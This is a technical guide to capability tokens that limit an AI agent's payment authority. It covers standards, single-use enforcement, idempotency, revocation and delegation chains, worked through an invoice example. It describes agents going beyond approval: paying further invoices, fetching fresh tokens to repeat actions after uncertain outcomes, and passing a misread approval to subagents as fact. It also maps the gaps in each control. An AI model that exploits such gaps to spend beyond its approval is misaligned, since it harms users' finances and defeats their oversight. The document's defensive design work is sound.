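*AgentCap* treats the wrapper as trusted, so this is not a flaw under its own assumptions. It becomes one if a builder copies the token format into a less secure harness or runs the wrapper where the agent's commands can alter it. The log may not reveal a swap either, because the contents listed for each entry don't include the arguments, only the agent, permission, intent, token identifier and reason. The token could include a hash of the arguments as a fourteenth part, which the gateway would recompute from the actual call. A faulty wrapper could then still request the wrong payment, but it couldn't send a payment other than the one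 the engine allowed.

The agent can also make more than one payment even though each token works only once. The policy engine issues tokens on request, and none of the seven conditions requires that the user approved this payment or that the agent hasn't already made it. After paying 4471, the agent can request a token for 4472 and will probably get it, because Halden's account is in a trusted record and paying bills is a permitted intent. It could also get a second token for 4471 after the time-out. AgentCap mainly protects against an agent that follows a stranger's instructions. To hold the agent to a single approval, a builder would have to add the user's decision as an eighth condition.

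AgentCap's policies have five kinds of block. A *grant* sets the conditions for one permission, *deny_combination* lists groups of permissions that an agent may not hold together, *delegation* governs handing permissions to other agents, *on_trust* sets what an agent loses when its score falls, and *workflow* lists the permissions that a legitimate task needs. Only the first four have any effect while the agent runs, so writing down a workflow of checking, paying and filing the receipt doesn't make the agent follow it.

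A program uses the workflow block to check the policy in advance for dangerous pairs, such as access to sensitive data together with a way to send messages out, and for tasks that the rules make impossible. In a customer-service policy with eight permissions, it found that no agent could delete a customer, because the prerequisite for deletion conflicted with a forbidden combination. Such mistakes are hard to see by reading the rules one at a time.

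### What existing standards bind

A builder who doesn't want to invent a token format can draw on three technical standards and one rule of payment law. Each is narrower than the token for invoice 4471 in a different way.

*Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396) comes closest to the token's middle fields. An application sends the transaction details as a structured object. The RFC's main example is a transfer of 123.50 euros to "Merchant A", with the account number and a payment reference. The server that issues tokens shows these details to the user and may add others that the user selects, such as the account to debit. It can then put the result in a signed token. The server must refuse objects with unknown fields, missing fields or invalid values.

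The standard defines five common fields, and a permission covers every combination of the values listed in one object. If the agent requests the actions "pay" and "edit" for the data types "invoices" and "supplier records" in a single object, it may also edit supplier records, so it can change Halden's bank details. Using two separate objects avoids this. None of the common fields limits the number of uses, and the example token is valid for an hour, so a second payment of 4471 would go through unless the payment service counts uses itself.

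Lodderstedt and colleagues explain that there is no standard way to tell whether one request covers more access than another, because the meaning of the fields depends on the service. In the June draft standard *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, Zehavi (2026) points out that the original standard also lacks a machine-readable description of the permitted types, so an agent that meets a new payment service can't find out from the service which details to include. The draft would add such descriptions and a standard error message for requests with too little detail.

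RFC 9449, known as DPoP, binds a token to its holder. For each request, the client signs a proof that covers the HTTP method, the URL, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The server should accept a proof only for seconds or minutes, and it can store the identifiers to catch repeats.

The proof doesn't cover the body of the request, where a payment service would normally expect the invoice number and the amount. Fett and colleagues left the body out to keep the method simple and rely on the encrypted connection to protect it. That helps against thieves but not against an agent with access to its own key, which can produce a fresh, valid proof for invoice 4472. The standard allows extra information in the proof, so a builder can include the hash of the arguments.

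Authorization under the Model Context Protocol is optional and applies to servers reached over the web. It uses OAuth bearer tokens, each issued for one server. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to reject tokens issued for other servers and forbids it to pass the tokens it receives to other services. This stops a token for the payment server from working at the mail server. Within the payment server, scopes limit what a token can do, so a token that can pay 4471 can also pay 4472.

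The protocol also tends to make tokens broader as a task goes on. When a token lacks a scope that an operation needs, the server responds with the required scopes. The client is supposed to request a new token with those scopes plus all the ones it had requested before, so that it doesn't lose permissions it may need later. An agent that begins by reading invoices and then makes one payment ends up with a token for both. This is convenient when a person is operating the application, but it lets an agent that was approved for one payment keep making payments. A builder can add the missing limits at the gate. In the July 2026 version, each web request has to name its tool in a header, and a server can have selected arguments copied into headers as well. A gate that reads the invoice number from a header must also check that it matches the one in the request body.

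The payment rule is the oldest of the four and in some ways the strictest. The European regulation calls it dynamic linking. A payer who approves an online payment must see the amount and the payee, and the approval produces a code specific to both, which is in effect a capability token for one payment. Changing the amount or the payee makes the code invalid, and the bank may accept the code only once.

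The regulation does not prescribe a technology. In *Definition of payee for dynamic linking*, the European Banking Authority answers a question about devices that accept only digits. It says the code may include part of the account number or none of it, as long as the bank meets the requirements in some other way. A builder who copies this approach and hashes only the last few digits would need another check on the full number, since two accounts can end in the same digits. In a separate answer, the authority says the code need not originate on the payer's device.

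Dynamic linking doesn't cover the invoice. If 4471 and 4472 both come to 840 euros, a code for one fits the other, although the agent could pay only one of them with it. The rule for batches is looser still. A single code can cover many payments if it is specific to the total and to the payees, but the regulation doesn't require it to fix how much each payee receives. With the forty invoices that total 18,400 euros, an agent could overpay Halden and underpay somebody else without changing either. (The European Union is revising its payment law. According to Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026), the member states' ambassadors approved a package in April that also covers strong authentication.)

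| Building block | What it binds | What it leaves open | What can get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich Authorization Requests | The details that the service defines, such as amount and payee | Number of uses, and how to compare two requests | A second payment of 4471 |
| DPoP | The token to a key, and each proof to an address and a time | The body of the request | Invoice 4472, if the agent can use the key |
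| Model Context Protocol | The token to one server and a set of scopes | The individual call and its arguments | Invoice 4472, or 4471 again |
| Dynamic linking | One approval to an amount and a payee | The invoice, and the split within a batch | Invoice 4472 in place of 4471, if the sums match |
| *AgentCap* | One call to an agent, session, action and resource | The arguments | Another amount or payee, if the wrapper fails |

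The first three blocks can be combined. The token for 4471 could contain a Rich Authorization Requests object with the payment details, name one tool server as its recipient, and use DPoP with the hash of the arguments added to each proof. The builder can also adopt dynamic linking's protected display and its rule that the approval works once. The builder still has to define the payment object's fields, defaults and comparison rules, because no standard can cover details specific to this company, such as its two accounts to debit or a supplier's invoice numbers that may begin with a zero.

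## Setting expiry, number of uses and revocation

An expiry time limits how long a token works, not how often. Take a token for invoice 4471 that is valid for five minutes but has no use limit. An agent that makes two calls a second can present it

2 × 60 × 5 = 600

times. At 840 euros a call, the 150,000 euros in the company's account would last for 178 payments, or about a minute and a half. A shorter life reduces the damage but doesn't remove the problem, since a token valid for 30 seconds still permits 60 calls.

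A broader token, such as one that covers any listed supplier, is a more realistic danger, since an agent is unlikely to pay one invoice 600 times. At two payments per second, the agent could pay all forty invoices in 20 seconds. Agents often carry an approval over to another action in the very next turn, long before a token expires.

Here are three tokens for payments to listed suppliers, in a case where the agent finishes its task after one minute:

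| Token | Calls it permits | What is left after the task |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes, no use limit | Up to 600 | Four more minutes of payments |
| Five minutes, one use | 1 | Nothing, or one payment if the agent hasn't used it |
| Until the session ends, no use limit | Up to 57,600 in eight hours | Payments for the rest of the day |

The session-bound token outlives its task because people use one session for several jobs, so the harness should withdraw it when the task ends.

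An expiry time is still worth setting. It invalidates tokens the agent never used, limits how long a stolen copy works, and ends access if the harness crashes before it can revoke them.

### The cached login of sudo

The Unix command sudo, which runs another command with administrator rights, grants a permission that expires but has no use limit. After a user types the password, sudo doesn't ask for it again for five minutes.

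The Sudo project (2022) explains in *Running sudo without updating cached credentials* that every further sudo command restarts the five-minute limit on a cached login. Even checking whether the login is still cached restarts the limit, unless the user adds an option introduced in version 1.9.12. An agent that runs a sudo command every four minutes would never be asked for the password again.

According to Arch Linux's manual page *SUDO(8)*, sudo by default caches the login separately for each terminal. This doesn't stop an agent working in the user's own terminal from using the cached login. The login also isn't tied to an action, so a password typed to install one program can let the next command delete another.

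Administrators can set sudo's cache timeout to zero so that users must authenticate every time, and the Sudo project reports that many sites disable the cache. Users can also clear their cached authentication early with a command. An agent token is safer if it expires a fixed time after approval, however often it is used.

### Two copies of a token at two gates

To enforce a single use, a gate has to record which tokens it has accepted, because a copy has the same valid signature as the original. A single gate can keep its own list of used identifiers. If a company runs two gates so that payments continue when one fails, the gates have to share that list.

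For example, the harness sends the payment of 4471, gets no answer within a second and sends it again, and the copy reaches the other gate. If each gate has its own list, both find the token unused and both pay. A shared list fails too if the gates read it and write to it in separate steps:

1. Gate A looks up the token and finds it unused.
2. Gate B looks up the token and finds it unused.
3. Gate A marks it as used and pays 840 euros.
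4. Gate B marks it as used and pays 840 euros.

The fix is to look up the entry and mark it as used in one atomic step, during which nothing else can change it. Each gate sends the database an update that changes "unused" to "used" only if the entry still reads "unused", so the update succeeds for only one of the two gates.

If the gate marks the token as used before paying and then crashes, the token can't be used again and Halden hasn't been paid. If the gate marks it after paying, the race can happen again. The list therefore needs a state between unused and used.

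### Reserve, then commit

*Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) describes a procedure with such a state. The document is an individual's Internet-Draft from September 2026, a work in progress rather than a standard, and it expires in March 2027. It deals with spending budgets, but a single use can be treated as a budget of one.

All gates share one store, which records the total budget, the amount consumed and the amount reserved:

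remaining = total − consumed − reserved

Let 1,000 euros of the user's 20,000-euro ceiling be left when two gates each receive a payment of 840 euros. Each payment then goes through these steps:

1. Reserve. In one atomic step, the store checks that the permission is valid, that nobody has revoked it, that the identifier of this operation is new, and that the amount fits what remains. It then adds 840 euros to the reserved amount and gives the gate a secret that proves ownership of the reservation. The other gate's request now finds only 160 euros left and fails.
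2. Enter. Immediately before the gate contacts the bank, the store checks the owner, the deadline and any revocation again. It moves the 840 euros from reserved to consumed.
3. Commit. When the bank has answered, the gate records the operation as executed. If the gate can't tell what happened, it records the outcome as indeterminate. The budget doesn't change again.

If the gate crashes between steps 1 and 2, the store can show that no request went to the bank. It releases the money back to the budget but keeps the identifier so nobody can reuse it. After step 2, the money counts as spent even if nobody knows the outcome. Schrock argues that losing some usable budget is better than letting an agent use the same authority twice. A transfer that fails at the bank therefore still uses up 840 euros of the approval, and the user may have to approve more.

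The procedure recognizes a repeat only by its operation identifier, so an agent that gives each attempt a new identifier could pay invoice 4471 twice without exceeding the 20,000 euro limit. Schrock leaves it to the builder to add a check for actions that must not happen more than once. In the Halden case, the gate could derive the identifier from the invoice number.

The reference software comes from the draft's own team, and Schrock reports no independent implementation or production use. The software doesn't yet repeat the revocation check in step 2.

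### Ceilings that an agent can't split its way around

A limit on each payment doesn't limit the total. An agent limited to 1,000 euros per payment can still send Halden 8,400 euros in nine transfers.

*Insuring Every Action*, a May 2026 paper that proposes a risk budget for agents' actions, tested this kind of splitting. Its system sets aside a reserve for each risky action and blocks the action if the reserve exceeds the remaining budget. The system blocked a 500-dollar refund because it needed a reserve of 675 dollars and the budget was 500. But ten 50-dollar coupons, which add up to the same 500 dollars, all went through because each was small enough to need no reserve.

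The remedy was to add up everything that one merchant gives one customer within a period. If that sum is *E* dollars, the reserve is

1.5 × (*E* − 50) for *E* above 50, and otherwise zero.

For *E* = 500 this gives 675, whether the money goes out as one refund or ten coupons. The system must also calculate the reserve for the whole bundle before it runs any part, or the first few coupons would go out before the budget ran short. A monthly ceiling for each supplier would serve the same purpose for the unpaid invoices.

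### The payment succeeds but the reply gets lost

The gate sends the bank a request to pay 840 euros for invoice 4471. The bank makes the transfer, but the connection breaks before the reply arrives. The agent sees the same time-out it would see if the request had never reached the bank.

| Rule | What happens on the second attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retry as a new request | The bank treats it as another payment | Halden receives 1,680 euros |
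| Single use, no saved result | The gate refuses the used token | Halden has its money, but the agent can't confirm it and the task is stuck |
| Single use, new token on request | The issuer creates a second token from the same approval | Halden receives 1,680 euros |
| Same idempotency key on each attempt | The bank recognizes the key and returns the first result | Halden receives 840 euros, and the agent gets its confirmation |

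An idempotency key is an identifier that the sender attaches to a request so that the receiver can recognize a repeat. If a payment request never arrived, the retry makes the payment for the first time. The sender doesn't need to know whether the first request arrived.

*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often obtain a new token for an old approval when an action's outcome is uncertain. The researchers gave agents from three model families 282 high-risk actions and left the outcome of each one uncertain. In 39.8% of 10,152 runs, the agent requested the same action again. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement, 46% after a time-out, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. Every run included one of these disruptions, so the rates don't apply to ordinary work. Standard single-use tokens prevented none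 of the repeats, because the issuer supplied a new token each time.

The CapLease system keeps one record for each combination of action and user confirmation. If the agent asks again, it gets the existing record back and no new right to pay. The record moves from "issued" to "prepared" before the call and to "committed" after it, much as in Schrock's procedure. CapLease computes the idempotency key from the record, so every retry uses the same key. If the user taps "approve" twice because the screen is slow, both taps must count as one confirmation.

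CapLease allowed no duplicate payments or other duplicate effects in the tests, which included 12,000 runs where the researchers killed and restarted processes. An ordinary server-side ledger with the same records did equally well, so the protection comes from the stored record, and builders can get it without adopting a new token format. The protection also depends on putting calls into a standard form. Writing forms for each tool cut the share of equivalent calls that the system failed to recognize as equivalent from 13.9% to 0.9%.

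When the receiving service ignored the idempotency key, duplicates occurred again. In that case, the gate can't guarantee that a payment is made only once, and the look-or-ask rule applies before any new attempt.

Payment companies already offer such keys, with different rules. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the first version of its API saves the first response and returns it to every retry, even if it was a server error, so an agent that retries with the same key will keep getting that error. The second version tries to complete failed work and doesn't repeat work that succeeded. Stripe also returns an error if a request reuses a key with different details, so an agent can't use the key from a payment of 840 euros to send 8,400 euros.

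Stripe may remove idempotency keys after 24 hours, and it then treats a later request with the same key as new. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of only 30 minutes. If a payment times out on Friday and an agent retries it on Monday, the agent could pay twice with either company, even if it uses the same key. After a long break, the agent has to check the payment's status before retrying.

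*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) proposes a common way to send idempotency keys in web requests. A newer version (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) is still a draft. The model shouldn't choose the key, because it may generate a new one for each attempt.

Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a simple test of whether a retry creates a duplicate request. An agent requests access to a dashboard, and the tester cuts the connection after the server has saved the request but before the tracking number reaches the agent. The agent then retries. The test passes if exactly one request exists and the retry returns the original tracking number.

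### Approvals that go stale

At 2:00 p.m. the user approves a payment of 840 euros for invoice 4471. At 2:03 a credit note arrives for damaged paper, and the bookkeeper lowers the invoice to 640 euros. At 2:04 the agent presents its token. The signature is valid, the token is unused and unexpired, and the call matches the token exactly, so the gate would pay 200 euros too much.

A precondition such as "4471 is unpaid" doesn't catch this, because the invoice is still unpaid. Somebody would have had to foresee that the amount could change. *Insuring Every Action* avoids the need for foresight by binding the token to a fingerprint, a hash of the data that the system read before it issued the token. Its protocol has three phases:

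1. Quote. The system puts the proposed action in a standard form, reads the data it depends on and calculates the reserve.
2. Bind. It subtracts the reserve from the budget in one atomic step. It then issues a token that contains the hash of the action, the hash of the data, the largest permitted reserve, the version of the policy and an expiry time.
3. Commit. The executor computes the hashes again and compares them with the token. If the data has changed, the token no longer works. The system must then prepare a new quote or take a safer action, such as drafting the payment for a person to approve.

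The fingerprint for 4471 would change at 2:03, and the user would get a new prompt for 640 euros. The executor also checks the permitted reserve and refuses the same payment if it would now need more than the token allows.

A builder has to choose what goes into the fingerprint. If it covers Halden's whole supplier record, a change of telephone number cancels the payment, but if it covers only the invoice's status, it misses the credit note. For a payment, the amount, the currency, the supplier's account number, the status and the matching order are probably enough. The data needs a standard form, as the arguments of a call do.

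*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system that freezes each argument before checking the call, either by copying the value or by pointing to a particular version of a record. The system refuses any call that depends on data it can neither copy nor identify by version.

Fingerprints can miss changes in two ways. The data can change after the gate compares the hashes but before the bank acts. Schrock points out that keeping this interval short reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. A change in the world also doesn't affect the hash until someone records it. If the paper arrived wet and nobody has told the bookkeeper, the ledger stays the same.

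People's roles can change too. In Biometric Update's example, an employee asks for access to a customer's dashboard, and her request waits for an approver. Before granting access, the system checks that she still works on that customer's account and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard. If she has moved to other work, the request goes to review.

Fingerprints can also interfere with retries. After the lost reply, the ledger may already show 4471 as paid, so its fingerprint no longer matches. A gate that compares fingerprints first will reject the retry, and the task is stuck again. The gate should therefore look first for an existing operation with the same key and, if it finds one, return or recover that result. Only new operations have to pass the fingerprint and expiry checks. In Schrock's draft, expiry likewise prevents new payments from starting but doesn't stop the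 gate from settling one that started in time.

### Checking offline or revoking at once

A user may change their mind a minute after approving. How fast the withdrawal takes effect depends on where the gate gets its information. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* describes the trade-off: if the receiver can validate everything about a token by itself, revoking it is extremely hard or even impossible. The proposal lists several ways to soften this, including:

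- tokens that last about five minutes and that the agent must renew, so that a revoked agent fails at the next renewal;
- a service that tells the gate whether a given token is still valid;
- a cryptographic accumulator, which is a short published value that represents a whole set of tokens. Each token comes with a proof that the gate checks against the latest value.

*Vouchsafe* (2026) uses tokens that a gate can check offline because they contain everything it needs. A revocation is another signed record that somebody has to deliver to the gate. Until it arrives, an attacker can still use the old token there. The advantage is that all gates with the same records reach the same decision, with or without a network.

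| How the gate checks | When a withdrawal takes effect | If the central store is down |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | When the token expires | Payments continue, but nobody counts uses across gates |
| Five-minute tokens with renewal | At the next renewal | Payments continue until the current tokens expire |
| A published list or accumulator | When the gate fetches the next version | The gate relies on an old version or stops |
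| The central store at every call | At once, unless the bank already has the request | Payments stop |

Delay is a weak argument against the central check. In CapLease's tests, issuing, preparing and committing together took 0.92 milliseconds on average. A store in another building would add network time, but that delay is acceptable for a bank transfer. The main drawback is that all payments stop if the store fails.

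Letting the gate continue without the store during an outage brings back the 600 calls and the two copies. For companies that can't share one store, Schrock's draft suggests a better arrangement in which each gate has its own limit. Two gates could each get 2,000 of the 20,000 euros in advance and keep their own counts. The agent could then spend at most 4,000 euros during an outage, provided the central store has already deducted that sum. No one can promise immediate revocation during the outage. According to Schrock, the longest delay is the remaining life of the gate's permission, plus the uncertainty of its clock and the time the gate needs to act.

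Restarting the store from a backup can also cause trouble. Xu and colleagues assume that the store never returns to an earlier state. If the company restores the noon backup at three o'clock, every token used in between will look unused. Most of those tokens will have expired by then, which is another reason to give tokens short lifetimes. The restored approval records are more dangerous because the issuer could create new tokens from them, so someone should compare them with the bank's list of transfers before the issuer uses them.

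Revocation can also race with payment, as when the user presses "stop" while the gate is about to pay. In Schrock's draft, the store puts the two events in order. If the revocation comes before step 2, the gate must not contact the bank. If step 2 comes first, the payment counts as spent and the user has to recover the money another way. A gate that relies on a saved copy of the token's status can't guarantee this ordering.

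The draft also includes an emergency freeze for a whole group of permissions. Each reservation stores the group's current number, and a freeze increases that number, so payments that have reserved money but not yet reached the bank can't proceed. An automatic monitor may have the power to freeze payments but not to restore them. Revoking everything an agent has passed on to others requires further rules.

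### Renewal on long tasks

Processing forty invoices with checks in between may take all morning, so the harness has to keep renewing a five-minute token. Each renewal lets the issuer enforce a revocation, but it can also extend the agent's permission without the user deciding again. If the issuer renews on request whenever nobody has objected, one approval can produce 96 tokens in eight hours. The user has then in effect granted a standing permission, even though each token lasts only five minutes.

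The problem is worse if the counters reset each time, because the agent could then spend up to 20,000 euros every five minutes and empty the 150,000-euro account within 40 minutes.

The remedy is to keep the approval and the token as separate records. The approval has its own end time, total and list of paid invoices. A renewal creates a token that expires no later than the approval and draws on what is left of the total. CapLease works this way. A new session or a different agent may change the existing record, but another right to act requires a new confirmation by the user.

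The issuer should refuse to renew if the task has ended, the ceiling is used up or the company's rules have changed. If twelve invoices are left when the approval ends, the agent can present them in one list for a new decision. Schrock's draft also rules out a grace period after a revocation. If the agent needs to clean up, for example by cancelling transfers it has scheduled for the evening, it needs a separate permission that covers only the cleanup.

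### Settings by type of action

The values below are untested starting points for the company in the example. If the central store is down, lookups and drafts can continue, but the other actions should wait.

| Action | Expiry | Uses and ceiling | When a withdrawal takes effect | After a time-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a payment's status | End of the task, in five-minute tokens | No fixed number, but a limit per minute | At the next renewal | Repeat the lookup |
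| Edit a draft summary | End of the task, in five-minute tokens | One document | At the next renewal | Read the draft, then repeat if necessary |
| Pay invoice 4471 | Five minutes after the approval | One payment of 840 euros | At once | Retry with the same key, or look up the transfer if the key may be gone |
| Pay listed suppliers | End of the day for the approval, five minutes for each token | One payment per invoice, 1,000 euros each, 20,000 in total | At once | Retry with the same key for that invoice |
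| Change Halden's bank details | Two minutes after the second person's approval | One change, tied to a fingerprint of the old record | At once | Read the record before any new attempt |
| Email Halden its own ledger entries | Five minutes after the approval | One message to one address, tied to a fingerprint of the attachment | At once | Check the sent mail, and ask if it doesn't settle the matter |

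## Passing limited authority to subagents and other services

After paying invoice 4471, the agent hands the rest of the queue to a subagent with a message such as "Pay invoices 4472 and 4473 from Halden Paper. The user has approved them." A subagent usually begins with a fresh context, so this message takes the place of a user's request. The user approved only 4471, but the subagent can't see that conversation, so the approval appears to cover 4472 and 4473. This can happen without deception, because a main agent that has misread the "yes" to 4471 as approval for the other invoices will pass its mistake on as fact.

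Asking the main agent for confirmation doesn't help, because that agent would repeat the same mistake. In *AgentCap*, a message from one agent to another can convey information but can't grant authority. The gate ignores the claim about the user's approval and checks only the subagent's own token.

The subagent could get that token from the issuer after a new approval. Or the main agent could derive it from a token it already holds, provided the new one permits no more than the old. This is called attenuation. If *C(T)* is the set of calls that a token *T* permits, the condition is

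*C(child)* ⊆ *C(parent)*.

The token for invoice 4471 can't serve as the parent here, because any token derived from it could at most pay invoice 4471. The user first has to approve the other invoices.

### From five invoices to one payment

Suppose the user approves a list of five more invoices, 4472 to 4476, totaling 3,000 euros. The main agent gives the subagent the two from Halden, 4472 for 790 euros and 4473 for 460 euros. To make the first payment, the subagent gives a token for 4472 alone to a small program that submits payments.

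| Field | Main agent's token | Subagent's token | Token for the payment | Rule at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Pay invoice | Pay invoice | Pay invoice | No new tools |
| Invoices | 4472 to 4476 | 4472 and 4473 | 4472 | No new invoices |
| Total in euros | 3,000 | 1,250 | 790 | No higher |
| Number of payments | 5 | 2 | 1 | No higher |
| Expiry | 3:00 p.m. | 2:30 p.m. | 2:10 p.m. | No later |
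| Further handovers | 2 | 1 | 0 | Lower each time |
| User, approval, account to debit | As approved | The same | The same | Equal |
| Holder's public key | Main agent's | Subagent's | Payment program's | The new holder's |
| Hash of the parent token | None | Of the main agent's token | Of the subagent's token | Must match |

Each holder signs the token it passes on. The payment program then sends all three tokens with its call, and the gate works back from the last one:

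1. Compare the call with the last token. It must be a payment of 790 euros for 4472.
2. Check the last token's signature with the subagent's public key, which is in the subagent's token. Then check the hash of the parent and compare the fields by the rules in the table.
3. Do the same for the subagent's token, using the main agent's key.
4. Check the main agent's token with the issuer's public key. This token is the root of the chain.
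5. Check that no token in the chain has expired and that nobody has withdrawn one.
6. Check that the sender has the private key that belongs to the last token.

If the subagent adds invoice 4480 to the payment program's token, step 2 fails. The hash prevents the subagent from attaching its token to another, broader parent token that the issuer once gave to the same key.

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) instead describes a check that runs from the root down. Either direction works if the gate checks every step.

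Attenuation can't prevent an agent from passing on the wrong part of its authority. If one of the five invoices is fraudulent and an email has misled the main agent, that agent can give the subagent a token for that invoice, and the token chain will still be valid. Niyikiza acknowledges this risk and recommends limiting the number of handovers, since each one adds an agent that the gate has to trust.

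### What counts as narrower

*AgentCap* states its rule formally. A derived token τ′ is an attenuation of its parent τ, written τ′ ⊑ τ, when

*a′* = *a*, *r′* = *r*, *b′* ≤ *b*, *e′* ≤ *e* and *d′* < *d*.

Here *a* is the action, *r* the resource, *b* the number of calls, *e* the expiry and *d* the number of further handovers. If every step in a chain satisfies the rule, the last token is also an attenuation of the root token. Since *d* must fall at each step, the chain must end. A policy also specifies which types of agent may delegate to which. The sample banking policy lets a supervisor delegate to a worker, to a depth of three.

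In its own tests, the system rejected all nine attempts to enlarge delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. But the rule's equal signs make it too coarse for the chain above. The resource in the sample policy is the bank account's transfers, and a child token must keep that same resource. The main agent can therefore give the subagent two payments instead of five, but it can't use the token to specify which two.

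*DelegateGuard* (2026) lets a child token be narrowed in more ways. The token's purpose, the kinds of data it covers, the operations it allows and the places it may send data must all stay within the parent's limits. In one example, an agent that may read, change and send a confidential contract creates a helper that can only reformat the text and send it to the user. If the agent tries to add an outside web address as a destination, the system refuses to create the helper's token. Similarly, a subagent that checks invoices could get permission to read the ledger and report to the main agent, but not to email the ledger to Halden.

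For some limits, narrowing means adding rather than removing. A list of forbidden accounts must not get shorter, for example. Limits written as formulas are harder still. Take a parent that requires "amount < 10000" and this child:

```
(amount < 10000) && true || amount < 1000000
```

The child's formula permits any amount below a million, because "and" (&&) binds more tightly than "or" (||). A careless check would still accept it because it begins with the parent's condition. Niyikiza requires the parent's formula to appear unchanged in parentheses, with each addition in its own parentheses and joined by "and". The gate rejects any other formula, even one that is narrower. For the invoices, plain lists and maximum amounts are safer than formulas.

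A token with separate lists of allowed values permits every combination of them, as in Rich Authorization Requests. For example, a token that lists invoices 4472 and 4473 and amounts of 790 and 460 euros allows a payment of 790 euros for invoice 4473, even if that invoice is for only 460 euros. To prevent this, the gate should take the amount and account for each invoice from the ledger, or the token should list each payment's invoice, amount and account together.

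### Macaroons: each limit hashed into the next

The best-known method for narrowing a token without asking its issuer comes from macaroons, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced in 2014. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and one keyed hash, the tag. The issuer computes the first tag from a secret key *K*. Anyone who adds a caveat uses the current tag as the key for the next:

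*t*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

*t*₁ = HMAC(*t*₀, "invoice is 4472 or 4473")

*t*₂ = HMAC(*t*₁, "expires at 2:10 p.m.")

HMAC is a standard keyed hash. The payment program receives the identifier, both caveats and *t*₂. It can add a third caveat using only *t*₂, but it can't remove the expiry because that would require *t*₁, which it can't compute from *t*₂. A holder can therefore add limits but not remove them. The gate uses *K* to recompute the tags from the beginning and compares the result with *t*₂.

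The gate also tests the call against every caveat. If the subagent adds "invoice is 4480", the macaroon permits nothing, because no invoice is both 4480 and one of the first two. So a macaroon gate never has to check whether one limit is narrower than another. The tokens in Niyikiza's draft replace the parent's limits with new ones, and the gate tests the call only against the last token's limits, so the draft needs long rules for comparing limits.

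Macaroons, like anything based on a keyed hash, require the gate to hold the issuer's secret, so they don't suit a payment that goes through an outside bookkeeping service with its own gate. Basic macaroons also have no holder binding.

In June 2026, Neil Madden asked on the OAuth standards mailing list why the new draft did not use macaroons. He said that when an agent adds a caveat to a macaroon and passes on only the new tag, the next agent cannot recover the broader token. The draft instead leaves every parent token valid and includes it in the chain, so he asked what would stop the last agent from using a parent. Niyikiza, who signed the reply as Niki (2026), answered that the last agent would also need the parent holder's private key. The draft deliberately keeps the parent valid because a main agent often creates several narrower tokens and keeps its own authority. However, if someone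 steals the main agent's key, they can use its authority over all five invoices until the token expires or someone revokes it.

### Asking a server or narrowing the token offline

OAuth Token Exchange, published in 2020 as RFC 8693, relies on the authorization server instead. To pass on part of its authority, an agent sends its token to the server and requests one with a smaller scope. The server decides whether to issue it. The new token can include a record of who acted earlier, but as Niyikiza points out, that record is only informative, and a gate can't use it to prove that each step narrowed the authority. Every handover also needs a round trip to the server, so nobody can delegate while it is down.

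*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) also relies on a server. Whenever work moves to another agent, a token service replaces the token, updates the information about the agent and leaves the user's identity unchanged.

Coetzee (2026), in *Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)*, combines the two approaches. An agent gets its first token through RFC 8693, after the server has verified which program is asking. From there the chain has three types of token:

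- a root token, which sets the largest scope and the number of handovers;
- delegated tokens, each within the scope of its parent;
- a transaction token, which lasts for seconds and can include a hash of the tool, the arguments and the target.

These match the three tokens for the invoices. Each also carries the same coded reference to the person who authorized the root, and the gate rejects any chain in which that reference changes. The reference shows that a particular person authorized the root, but not that they wanted invoice 4472 paid.

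The drafts differ on what happens when a child leaves out a limit, but neither lets the omission remove the limit. In SPT-Txn, the nearest ancestor's limit still applies because the gate checks the call against every scope in the chain. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) likewise defines an agent's effective authority as the intersection of all unexpired permissions in the chain. In the March version of Niyikiza's draft, the gate rejects a child that drops one of its parent's argument limits.

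SPT-Txn treats every number as a maximum, so it mishandles minimums. If a builder adds "approvers required: 2" to the scope, a child token that requires only 1 approver passes as narrower, although it loosens the rule. Such a minimum has to go into the gate's own policy.

| Method | Status | Who narrows the token | What the gate needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaroons | Research paper, 2014 | The holder, offline | The issuer's secret key |
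| OAuth Token Exchange | Published standard, RFC 8693, 2020 | The server, at each handover | A valid token from the server |
| Raut's transaction tokens | Individual draft, May 2026, expires 23 November 2026 | The server, at each handover | A valid token from the service |
| Niyikiza's attenuating tokens | Individual draft, June 2026, expires 17 December 2026 | The holder, offline | The whole chain and the issuer's public key |
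| Coetzee's SPT-Txn | Individual draft, July 2026, expires 20 January 2027 | The delegating party, which a registry must list | The whole chain, with saved copies of the registry and revocation lists |

The March version of Niyikiza's draft had separate tokens for delegating authority and for calling tools, so a main agent could delegate the authority to make payments without being able to make them itself. The June version no longer lists the two token types among its terms, but a builder can still use separate tokens.

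Offline checking is less useful for payments than it first appears. Niyikiza's tokens don't limit how often an agent makes a permitted call, so the payment program could pay 4472 twice by signing a fresh request each time. Preventing that requires the same central store as single-use tokens. Once every payment depends on that store, asking a server at each handover adds little risk, so a company that runs both the issuer and the gate should probably ask. Offline chains make more sense when someone else runs the gate, or when many subagents only look things up.

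### Access that turns up during the task

Attenuation assumes that all authority starts with the root token, but a call can also bring in new authority. Suppose a page of invoice 4473 is missing, and the user lets the agent open an account on Halden's web portal to download it. The portal returns a key that can download invoices and place orders in the company's name. The user approved opening the account without any mention of orders.

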